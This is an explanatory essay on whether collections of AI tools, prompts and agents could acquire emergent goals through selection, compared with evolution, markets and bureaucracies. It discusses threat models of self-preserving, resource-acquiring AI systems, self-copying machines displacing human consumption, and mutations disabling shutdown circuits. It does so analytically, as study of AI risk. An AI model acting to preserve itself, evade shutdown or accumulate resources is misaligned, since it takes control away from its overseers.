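# How Speed, Exact Copying and Intelligent Components Limit Comparisons of AI with Evolution, Markets and Bureaucracies

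## What is being compared, and why might tools add up to an agent?

An AI ecosystem is a collection of AI models, tools, prompts and agents, called components, that people use together and that people or programs copy, modify, keep or drop. An agent, in the software sense, is a program that plans and takes actions with little supervision. Researchers who try to predict how such ecosystems will behave often borrow from evolutionary biology, the economics of markets and the study of bureaucracies. All three fields describe parts that have no common goal but together behave as if they had one. If the comparison holds, a collection of harmless AI tools could come to pursue a goal that no engineer gave it. How far it holds is in dispute, because AI components change faster than organisms, firms or offices, people can copy them exactly, and many of them can reason.

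Suppose a company sells automated programming, and a customer reports a bug. One model, the planner, splits the repair into steps, a second writes the code, and a third tests it. The models use tools from a registry, a catalogue to which outside developers contribute, which ranks tools by how often other jobs have used them. Developers copy the tools at the top of the list and adjust them. Unpopular tools fall down the list, and their makers stop maintaining them. The models are used only to fix bugs, and the developers want only to have a popular tool. But a tool that needs five calls per job climbs the list faster than a rival that needs one, and developers then copy it. After some months the service might make far more calls than the repairs require, and might keep doing so after the company has tried to cut them.

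That company is imaginary, but its parts are ordinary, and real ecosystems can be much larger. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with a system at OpenAI in which roughly 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours, shared their intermediate findings, and proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. The designers of that system gave it a goal, and the harder case is a system with a goal that nobody supplied.

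### What counts as agency

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a behavioural test for agency. A group counts as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. People apply this test informally when they say that a country wants a treaty. The word "agency" can also imply consciousness, intentions or a sense of self, but the comparison does not require any of these.

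As it stands, the test is too easy to pass. A stone can be described as perfectly maximising a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, and that description will fit whatever the stone does. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also require a non-trivial agent to follow different policies in at least two settings of the rest of the system. The stone fails this requirement and, strictly speaking, so does a thermostat, because it would follow the same rule even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room.

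Their main example is the actor-critic design, a learning program with two parts. The actor picks actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic's only objective is to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward, yet the pair behaves like a single agent that maximises it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent description faithfully summarises the two-part one, including the effects of intervening on the parts. They also prove that no non-trivial agent appears at the higher level if every lower-level component follows a rule that stays fixed whatever happens elsewhere, provided the higher-level description does not lump different inputs together. A set of frozen tools is therefore not enough to make the coding service an agent. Something in the service has to adjust, whether that is a model that responds to the others or the loop of ranking, copying and revising.

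Agency in this sense also comes in degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries who voted on pollution levels, and tried to predict each country's choice by treating the country as one decision-maker. When the median vote decided, the prediction error was 88.6% lower than for a baseline that assumed nothing would change. Under a more elaborate rule, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others, the error was 95% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the one-agent model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. So the rule for combining members' choices can matter a great deal, apart from how much the members agree.

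Emergent agency is goal-directed behaviour by a whole system when none of its parts was designed to behave that way. The actor-critic program technically fits this definition, but engineers combine its two parts to get a system that seeks reward. Safety researchers worry about the cases where nobody wanted the result.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to judging agency by behaviour, because outward behaviour can easily mislead observers about what happens inside a system. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises a stricter definition, which requires an agent to be distinct from its environment, to initiate actions and to be guided by goals. An AI ecosystem fits the first condition poorly, because the coding service's planner may serve a dozen other companies and the registry belongs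 to someone else. Still, an outsider can run the behavioural test without settling where the system ends or what goes on inside it, which is a considerable advantage for predicting trouble.

### Three precedents

In natural selection, heritable traits vary through mutation and the reshuffling of genes. Variants persist when their carriers leave more offspring, without anyone choosing them. The resulting organisms feed, flee and guard their young as if they had adopted survival and reproduction as aims. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* describes the drive for reproductive success as a top-level goal that every organism inherits rather than chooses.

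A small model shows how far the apparent aim of a whole can part from the interest of its members. Lo and Zhao, building on earlier work by Thomas Brennan and Lo, suppose that each individual takes one of two actions, *a* or *b*. In any generation *a* succeeds for everyone with probability *p*, and otherwise *b* does. Those who took the successful action have *m* offspring each; the others have none. An individual out for the most offspring on average should always take the likelier action. But a lineage whose members all do this dies out the first time the luck turns. If a fraction *f* of the lineage takes action *a*, its expected growth rate is

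log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* equals *p*. At odds of three to one, the lineage that outgrows the rest is the one that keeps a quarter of its members on the worse bet. It looks prudent from outside, although no member has weighed any odds.

In a market, products, prices and ways of working vary. Firms that cover their costs survive and are imitated by rivals, while the others go bankrupt. Customers and lenders determine which firms survive, though each wants only a good purchase or a safe loan. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the surviving firms would therefore look like profit-maximisers even if no manager had worked out how to maximise profit.

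Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, got a similar effect with AI. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of twenty agents. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent that ran out of money was replaced by one with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. When agents were fined for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When they paid for every token (roughly, every word fragment) they produced, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less of their working also got more sums wrong. No agent knew the payment rule, got feedback or remembered earlier rounds. In a comparison group where agents were removed at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, a change that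 could not be distinguished from chance with ten runs. Some of the gain in the first market may therefore have come from the rewording. Accuracy fell in the second market but rose in the comparison group, so selection is the better explanation for the fall. By the behavioural test, each population, together with its bankruptcy rule, acted like something trying to stay solvent, although this is a very limited goal and the experimenters deliberately built in the selection.

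In bureaucracies, rules, forms, programmes and whole offices vary. Legislatures, ministers and senior officials keep some and end others, largely through the budget, and other governments copy what appears to work. Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), an essay on AI and older impersonal systems, describes state bureaucracies as systems of rules and categories that replicated themselves across the world. An office that spends its allotment and can point to demand for its services tends to get funds the next year. After enough rounds, the surviving offices are the ones that defend their budgets and outlive their original purpose, even if no member intended this. This is probably the weakest of the precedents, because a bigger office helps its officials' careers, so some of the office's goal was already present in its members.

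These cases resemble software in relying on a narrow signal. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) groups all three systems together because each reduces reality to a few simple inputs, such as bits, prices or entries on a form, and then looks for patterns in them. The usage count in a tool registry is the same kind of input. It records that a tool ran, but not whether the customer was better off.

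### General ability without a general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest argument that AI tools need not add up to an agent. Much writing on AI risk at the time pictured advanced AI as a single mind-like agent that improves itself. K. Eric Drexler instead proposed comprehensive AI services, in which general ability belongs to a growing pool of services, each with its own task, and one of those tasks is to build new services. His favourite example is translation. A translation system may draw on enormous knowledge of the world, but its task is just to translate the text it is given, and any scheme to gather resources or avoid shutdown would only waste computation.

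Drexler called the case for assuming that the pool as a whole is an agent "extraordinarily weak". Game theory has no standard way to add up the preferences of several agents, and a group of rational agents need not maximise anything jointly. Some services have opposed jobs, such as proposing a design and finding fault with it. A client can also take a question to one service or to its competitor, a choice that disappears if the two are one agent. Drexler also distrusted the comparison with organisms, which have to persist and reproduce. Engineers judge a system by its fitness for a purpose, create new instances by downloading files, and can treat its continued existence as optional.

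Yet the same report contains much of the opposite case. Drexler expected the system as a whole to tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, purely because of local incentives. Useful software stays in service, and competitive services bring in resources. He called these tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements like a plant's growth towards light, and denied that they give the system a will, any more than the global economy has one.

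That denial depends on planning. The difference is less sharp on the behavioural test, because a tropism that finds a new route when somebody blocks the old one is much like a goal for purposes of prediction. Drexler saw no clear boundary between rational maximising and "reactive behaviors shaped by blind evolution". He also granted that evolutionary pressure can turn lesser systems into powerful agents, and that the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour "must be a real concern". People could also use the services to build an agent deliberately.

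By 2023, with language models in wide use, Drexler had moved further in that direction. He still thought the services model described the industry well, but he now presented it as a model of a world where dangerous agents could emerge relatively easily, and perhaps unavoidably. One language model can provide many services, and the right prompt can make it act as a power-hungry schemer as easily as a translator. Drexler thought this weakened, but did not quite defeat, his earlier argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services.

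In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) go further and treat group agents as a plausible route to superhuman AI. Such groups could have motives distinct from those of their members, and could arise by design or from markets in AI services. The researchers argue that this might happen but do not offer an observed case.

### Three differences, two predictions

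Those who disagree over speed, copying and reasoning largely agree on the facts. A selection cycle is one round of producing variants, testing them, and keeping or copying some. It lasts years for large animals, but a tool registry could complete one in hours. A firm that imitates a rival gets some of it wrong, whereas the operator of an AI system can duplicate both its code and its memory state without loss, and can store, halt and restore the copies, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Reasoning separates AI mainly from biology, because a language model can read the ranking rules, while genes cannot work out what selection favours. Managers and officials can read rules too, but they cannot be duplicated.

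One prediction is that these differences make emergent agency arise sooner and in a stronger form. More cycles pass before anyone notices a drift. A trait that helps a component spread passes unchanged to every copy. Components that understand what keeps them in use can aim for it instead of waiting for a chance mutation. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes a related argument when he warns that natural selection will favour AIs over humans.

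The opposite prediction is that the same properties make an AI ecosystem easier to inspect, reverse and redesign than anything in nature or society. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists rapid updating, instant replication, precise measurement, real-time monitoring and controlled experiments among the distinctive features of AI selection. An engineer who has examined one exact copy has examined the stored contents of them all. A software operator can often restore a system to an earlier state, which no regulator can do with an industry.

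A result from economic theory shows how close the two predictions are. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If some machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from sound ones, the self-copiers take over in every stable equilibrium and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on the difficulty of telling the machines apart. Good provenance, meaning a record of which earlier versions, data and changes a component came from, would directly address that difficulty.

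Suppose the company running the coding service notices the surplus calls and caps them at three per job. The first prediction would gain support if total calls climbed back by some other route, such as tools that split one job into several, without any developer or manager aiming at that. A forecaster who treated the service as seeking calls would also need to have predicted this recovery better than one who tracked the tools separately. One recovery would not be enough, since a single stubborn developer could cause it. Recoveries would also have to come faster or go further where cycles are shorter, copies more exact or components better at reasoning, because otherwise the old precedents would explain them just as well.

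For the second prediction to hold, the company would have to trace the surplus to a particular change in one tool, carry out a rollback (a return to a version stored before the change), and see the calls stay down through many further cycles. Its oversight delay, the time from the start of the harmful change to when the correction takes effect, would have to be short enough that the pattern had not spread to places the company does not control. If the calls fell after the rollback but rose again through tools the company had never touched, that would count against the prediction.

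## What must be true for selection to build anything?

Both predictions assume that rounds of copying and discarding can shape a tool registry roughly as they shape species. Selection of some kind happens almost everywhere, but it usually builds very little. Biologists have a short list of conditions under which selection occurs, and an equation for how much change it causes. By these measures, firms and government agencies differ greatly from organisms.

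### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ. The differences affect how well they survive and reproduce. And fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too. Lewontin later required only the trait itself to be heritable, not fitness. Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that if tall parents have more children than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on.

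Very little in this list is specific to biology. Lewontin pointed out that offspring could resemble their parents through culture as well as through genes. Resources don't have to be scarce either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population. Even molecules in a test tube can meet the conditions. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy strands of RNA. In the presence of a chemical that interfered with copying, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. The tool registry also meets the conditions, since its tools differ, developers copy some more than others, and the copies resemble their originals.

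Lewontin called the three conditions sufficient as well as necessary, in a 1985 passage that *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces. Godfrey-Smith collected cases where the conditions hold and nothing evolves. One, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, has twelve individuals who differ in wealth. The richest have the most children, and rich parents tend to have rich children. The heritability is 0.74, where 1 would mean that a difference between parents carries over in full to their children. But some children end up a little poorer than their parents, which exactly cancels the effect of the rich having more children, so the next generation has the same spread of wealth as the last.

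A more serious weakness for anyone trying to predict what an AI ecosystem will become is that the conditions give no indication of how much change to expect. Both a population that grows slightly taller and one that evolves an eye satisfy them.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation in the early 1970s that separates selection from everything else that changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Give each variant a number *i*. Let *qᵢ* be its share of the population now and *qᵢ*′ the share that its copies have in the next round. Its fitness *wᵢ* is *qᵢ*′ divided by *qᵢ*, the factor by which its share grows. Let *zᵢ* be the trait of interest, such as calls per job, and *zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ* the average value of that trait among its copies. The change in the population's average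 is then

Δ*z̄* = Σ *qᵢwᵢ*(*zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*) − Σ *qᵢzᵢ*,

and separating the terms gives

Δ*z̄* = (Σ *qᵢwᵢzᵢ* − Σ *qᵢzᵢ*) + Σ *qᵢwᵢ*Δ*zᵢ*.

Shares always add up to one, so average fitness is one, which makes the bracket equal to the covariance of fitness and the trait. The result is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*),

where E stands for the average over the population.

The covariance term measures selection. It is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies, and zero when all variants have the same fitness or the same trait value. The transmission term measures the average difference between copies and their originals, weighted by the number of copies each variant leaves.

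Suppose four tools in the coding service's registry are equally common, and developers copy the ones that make more calls. In one case, the copies are exact. In the other, developers who copy tool D notice that two of its calls are redundant and remove them.

| Tool | Calls per job | Copies in the next round | Calls per job, exact copies | Calls per job, D trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | none left | none left |
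| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The average of fitness times calls is (0 + 2 + 4 + 10)/4 = 4. Subtracting the original average of 3 leaves a covariance of 1, so with exact copies selection adds one call per job in a single round. Trimming takes two calls off each of two copies, which makes the transmission term −4/4 = −1. The total change is zero, so anyone who watched only the average would miss the selection, which is as strong as before.

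The equation is true by definition, but it can't predict the next round because the covariance may change. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, and Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that.

### Do corporations evolve?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, used Price's equation to argue that selection acts on corporations but hardly makes them evolve. He was responding to Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue wherever actors compete for limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much selection there would be.

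Corporations compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies, but a spin-off may have little in common with its parent. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who cannot be copied into the new company. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation.

Corporations have also gone through few generations, at most ten by Yudkowsky's estimate, even if they copied themselves perfectly. In his example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can another gene that depends on it arise. Such a gene has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all.

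Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the firms that remain tend to be competent. Yudkowsky compared this to the night sky. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be visible, but a star that lasts does not pass on whatever made it last, so nobody expects future stars to contain intricate machinery for burning longer. This is one-off winnowing, whereas in cumulative selection the survivors pass their traits to a new generation, which goes through selection again, and this repeats many times.

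One bit is the information needed to halve a set of possibilities, so if one firm in 32 survives a wave of bankruptcies, selection has supplied at most five bits. A complex feature of a company, such as its accounting system, takes hundreds of bits to specify. Yudkowsky concluded that people supply nearly all of those bits by designing the feature, and that bankruptcy adds only a few.

His essay ends with a list of properties that together give selection enough cumulative force to produce complex adaptations:

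- things that replicate;
- large differences in their traits;
- large differences in how much they reproduce;
- a lasting correlation between the traits and reproduction;
- traits that pass down faithfully over many generations;
- births frequent enough that newcomers regularly make up a good part of the breeding population;
- many repetitions of all this.

Scarcity is not on the list because, once a population has used up its resources, the generations can continue only if large numbers of its members keep dying to make room for new ones.

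High fidelity on its own does not produce evolution either. Yudkowsky imagined self-copying molecular-scale machines whose designers encrypt the instructions so that a single error scrambles all of them. Every working machine would then carry the same instructions, leaving no variation in them for selection to act on. A fault outside the instructions might still pass from machine to machine. If it let a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, the fault would correlate perfectly with faster reproduction and still change almost nothing, because the effect of selection in Price's equation depends on covariance, which is small when the differences are small.

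### How much can build up

Copying fidelity is how closely a copy matches its original, including in its behavior. Its effect compounds over generations. If each generation inherits half of the previous generation's gain, about 6% of the original gain remains after four generations, compared with 99.6% if each inherits 99.9%.

If selection adds the same gain in every generation, the total approaches 1/(1 − *h*) times one generation's gain, where *h* is the fraction that each generation inherits. When *h* is one half, the total never exceeds two generations' worth of selection, however long the process runs. When *h* is 99.9%, the limit is a thousand generations' worth. A registry with poor copying would therefore reach its low limit sooner if its selection cycle took an hour instead of a year, but the limit would be the same.

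A population can change even when copying fidelity is low. Godfrey-Smith notes that offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. High fidelity becomes essential when one improvement has to be preserved while others are added to it.

In his 1971 work on the origin of life, the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how much information a population can maintain at a given error rate. If each symbol in a sequence of *L* symbols has a probability *u* of being copied wrongly, the chance of a flawless copy is (1 − *u*)^*L*. If the best sequence reproduces *s* times as fast as the average of the others, it can persist only if *s*(1 − *u*)^*L* is greater than 1. For small error rates, this means that *L* must be less than about (ln *s*)/*u*, a limit called the error threshold. Beyond it, errors accumulate faster than selection can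 remove them, and the best sequence is lost among its mutants.

With a twofold advantage and an error rate of 1% per symbol, the length limit is about 69 symbols. With one error per hundred million symbols, it is about 69 million. A stronger advantage helps little. At the 1% error rate, even a thousandfold advantage raises the limit only to about 690 symbols. The limit's dependence on the error rate matters more here than the exact figures, which do not carry over to real organisms because Eigen's simplest model treats all the other sequences as equally bad and ignores mutations that restore the best one.

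A model with smoother slopes gives much the same result. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) describes a population on a fitness hill, with offspring scattered around their parents. If the typical scatter is a tenth of the hill's width, Harris's formula puts long-run growth at about 90% of the peak rate when offspring can vary in two directions, but at less than 1% when they can vary in a hundred. A population on a lower, broader hill can therefore outgrow one on a taller, narrower hill, as experiments on viruses have confirmed.

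Suppose a company's success depends on 500 small habits, and a spin-off has a 99% chance of copying each one correctly. Its chance of copying them all correctly is under 1%. Computers, by contrast, can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so the limit that copying errors place on selection hardly matters for stored files. It could matter when a model rewrites a tool from a description instead of duplicating it.

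### When a few rounds are enough

Yudkowsky's conditions are about building something complicated, but a population can become dangerous without doing that, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. Suppose careless designers make nanobots that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit shuts them off. One mutation that disables the circuit could start unlimited growth. Bostrom's other example came from the economist Robin Hanson, who had written about space colonisers that burn up shared resources to spread faster. Even if such colonisers were very rare at first and never became more complex, selection could still ensure that they dominate the frontier.

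The arithmetic supports Bostrom. A variant that starts as one in a million and doubles relative to the others every round makes up about half the population after twenty rounds. Poor copying hinders complex adaptation, but it doesn't protect against this kind of spread. It may even increase the risk, because a single error can disable a restraint, while building one takes many correct steps.

This weakens any reassurance about AI that Yudkowsky's argument might offer, though it doesn't show that corporations evolve complex features by selection. Developers have already given language models the ability to write code and plan, so selection only has to choose among capable variants. When Pilgrim and colleagues penalised their agents for every token, accuracy fell without any new abilities evolving, because selection only had to favour terser prompts.

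In the same way, a registry could drift towards tools that make surplus calls. Finding a new route after the company caps those calls is harder. Either selection has to build that ability over many rounds, or the components must already have it.

### Firms that imitate

Another reader of the post, George Weinberg, objected that firms can copy a successful idea from each other without anything like biological reproduction. Someone replied that few American companies had adopted W. Edwards Deming's methods of statistical quality control, despite efforts going back to the 1930s. Weinberg then claimed only that other firms conceivably could copy a good idea. Another comment cited Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, which argues that selection acts on business plans rather than companies. The reply was that business plans probably copy poorly too, because people understand the same concept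 in different ways.

A similar idea appeared in organisational research well before this exchange. In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave a firm's routines, its settled ways of doing things, roughly the role that genes have in biology. Routines can outlast the people who follow them, and rivals can imitate them. On this view Yudkowsky should have counted generations of routines rather than generations of firms, since a routine can pass from firm to firm many times within the lifetime of a single firm.

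A firm may also take its pricing from one rival and its hiring from another, which leaves it without a clear parent. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to cases like this by letting parents and offspring be related to different degrees. So the mathematics does not rule out evolution by imitation, but how much of it happens again depends on copying fidelity.

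Research on culture suggests that the transmission term may account for most cultural change. In genetics that term is usually close to zero, because DNA copying is faithful and mutations are undirected. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that people nearly always change what they learn from each other, and in consistent directions.

Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each newcomer learned from five singers of the previous generation. In one run, newcomers preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random, but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the last run, singers of complicated songs had prestige and attracted more pupils, who simplified what they heard. Songs became simpler in all three runs, and the curves showing the decline in complexity look almost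 identical, even though selection in the last run favoured complexity throughout.

Something similar could happen when retailers copy a successful rival's stock system. If each retailer fixes whatever looks clumsy, stock systems across the industry could improve steadily for decades even if bankruptcies contribute almost nothing. This fits Yudkowsky's view that selection among firms explains little of their design. Measuring how much of a practice survives after four or five firms have copied it in turn would show whether imitation can also support cumulative selection.

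### Organisms, firms, agencies and AI components

Agencies look even less suited to selection than firms. They seldom close or produce offspring, and a statute usually sets the design of a new one. Written rules may pass from one government to another more or less intact, but the habits of the staff who apply them do not.

AI components are harder to score because some can design their own successors. Harris models programs that do this while people decide how much computing power each one gets. A successor may have little in common with its parent, and average fitness can then fall to zero. In the simplest case, each program has only one possible successor, which is worse than its parent, so there is never anything better to select. Harris proves that fitness will instead converge on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of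 starting a line of descendants just like itself. Faithful copying therefore matters even for systems that redesign themselves, though in this model it only has to happen some of the time.

The table applies Yudkowsky's conditions to all four. The scores are rough judgements. The last column covers tools, prompts and other components that people or programs can copy as files.

| Condition | Organisms | Firms | Agencies | AI components |
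|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Strong | Weak: rivals copy practices, seldom whole firms | Weak: governments sometimes imitate an office | Strong: duplicating a file is enough |
| Differences in traits | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Depends on editing, since exact copies add none |
| Differences in reproduction | Strong | Moderate: firms mostly just survive or fail | Weak: offices seldom close or multiply | Strong where a ranking steers developers to a few tools |
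| Lasting link between traits and reproduction | Strong while the environment is stable | Moderate: markets shift | Weak: budgets also follow politics | Strong while the ranking rule stays the same |
| Faithful long-range inheritance | Strong: about one error per hundred million bases | Weak | Weak to moderate: rules last better than habits | Strong for exact copies, uncertain for rewritten ones |
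| Frequent births | Strong | Weak | Weak | Potentially strong: a cycle could take hours |
| Many repetitions | Strong: up to millions of generations | Weak: ten at most, by Yudkowsky's estimate | Weak | Uncertain: the ecosystems are young |

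## How short are the selection cycles in AI ecosystems?

Selection cycles in AI ecosystems last from a few seconds to several months. Software that tests small changes to a program can run hundreds of cycles in an afternoon, while a developer of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) may release only a few versions a year. Whether these cycles are short enough to matter depends on how many a new variant needs to spread.

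### From cycles to calendar time

Suppose that a single copy of a new variant appears in a population of *N* components, and that in every cycle it leaves a fraction *s* more copies than its rivals do. The ratio of the variant to its rivals then grows by a factor of 1 + *s* per cycle. It starts at about 1/*N*, and by the time it reaches *N* only about one rival remains. The natural logarithm of the ratio therefore has to climb from −ln *N* to ln *N*. For small *s*, each cycle adds about *s* to it, so the takeover lasts about

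2 ln(*N*)/*s* cycles.

With a population of 100,000 and an advantage of 3%, this comes to 768 cycles, the figure in Yudkowsky's example. At 25 years per human generation, that is about 19,000 years. The same number of cycles would take about two years if each lasted a day, and 32 days if each lasted an hour.

The size of the population matters much less than the size of the advantage. A population of ten billion needs only twice as many cycles. For large advantages, ln(1 + *s*) replaces *s* in the formula, and a variant that doubles relative to its rivals in every cycle takes over in about 33 cycles. The formula also assumes that the advantage stays constant and that the variant survives its first few cycles, when chance eliminates most new variants.

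Short selection cycles existed long before AI. In rich broth, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so 768 generations take about 11 days. The biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of it in 1988, and they have since passed 75,000 generations. They now grow faster than their ancestors, and after more than 30,000 generations one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. None of them has evolved anything like planning. Short cycles alone evidently do not lead to sophisticated agency, although they help a population get around a fixed obstacle, as when bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic.

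Human institutions are at the other end of the scale. *The Mortality of Companies* (Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 listed American companies and reports that about half of any group disappear within roughly ten years, often because another company buys them. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Herbert Kaufman, 1976) reports that 148 of 175 American federal agencies from 1923 still existed fifty years later. At that rate, half of them would still exist after about two centuries. These figures are lifespans rather than selection cycles. Practices can spread between organisations much faster, so the table overstates how slowly firms and agencies change.

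| Population | What varies | What selects | What remains | One cycle | 768 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in rich broth | Genes | Growth and survival | Faster-dividing lineages | 20 minutes | 11 days |
| Humans | Genes | Survival and number of children | Genes of the larger families | 25 years | 19,000 years |
| Listed companies | Products and practices | Customers, lenders and buyers | Companies still trading | Half-life of about 10 years | About 8,000 years |
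| US federal agencies | Mandates and procedures | Legislators and officials | Agencies with a budget | Half-life of about 200 years | Over 150,000 years |
| Automated search | Programs, prompts or model designs | An automatic score | The best-scoring candidates | 8 seconds to 20 hours | 2 hours to 21 months |
| Training on live users | A model's responses | Users' reactions, turned into rewards | An adjusted model | 1.5 to 5 hours | 7 weeks to 5 months |
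| Live product tests | Models and settings | A comparison of user groups, then a company's decision | The preferred version | 5 to 14 days | 11 to 29 years |
| Tool and skill registries | Instructions, code and descriptions | Developers' choices | Revised and popular listings | Usually under a week between edits; 3 months for one registry to double | 15 years; 190 years |
| Fine-tuned models | Weights, tasks and licences | Developers looking for a model to adapt | Models that others build on | About a month in the longest chains | About 64 years |
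| Frontier models | Data, design and training methods | Company tests and customers | The new flagship and its methods | 1 to 3 months | 64 to 190 years |

In the last four rows, a variant with a 3% advantage would need more than a decade to take over, even with the shorter cycles, and few components will stay in use that long. Speed makes small advantages important only in automated search and in training on live users. Elsewhere, to take over, a variant has to be much better than its rivals at getting people to copy it.

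### Search and live training

*TurboEvolve* (2026) compares four systems that use a language model to rewrite code, score each version and build on the better ones. On a circle-packing puzzle, the fastest system took about 8 seconds per program tested and the slowest about 212. Runs lasted between one and four hours on average, and each cost around two dollars in model fees. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself, also search automatically.

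The same approach can improve AI models themselves. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent experiment with the training of a small language model for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The blogger adlrocha explains in *Auto-research* that a five-minute limit on each trial allows twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. Most of these trials produce no improvement, but each failure takes only five minutes.

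Counting cycles can therefore exaggerate how much change builds up. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 search runs of 100 cycles each. They traced each winning program back to its starting point and found a median of six inherited steps for mathematical problems and four for programming contests. Most of the other cycles went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier.

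Some companies now update their models in fast cycles, using data from their customers. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a Cursor tool that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase the reward it receives. In a simplified version of the reward scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

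The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Most of the gain came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which the reward encouraged.

Conventional product tests are much slower. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports experiments in which GitHub randomly gave some users a new version of its programming assistant and others the existing one. Most tests ran for at least seven days, some for fourteen, and the shortest for five. The length was meant to capture sustained use and even out differences between days of the week.

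### Registries and new models

Skills are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They have multiplied quickly since Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports a daily peak of 33,692 new skills on 7 April 2026.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, followed 84,200 skills on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that 83.1% of successive changes to a skill came within a week of each other, and only 6.0% came more than a month apart. But 58.5% of the skills changed fewer than five times after their creation, even though the researchers excluded skills with very short histories. People typically edit a skill a few times early on and then leave it alone. Even when these edits come quickly, there are far fewer of them than the many repetitions on Yudkowsky's list.

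Revising a listing is also different from selecting among listings. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, a registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The registry grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days. Three weeks later, 97.5% of those listings were still visible, and none of the seven features tested, including downloads and stars, consistently predicted which would remain. Removal therefore did little to select among skills. Users did more through their downloads, 46.93% of which went to the most popular tenth of skills.

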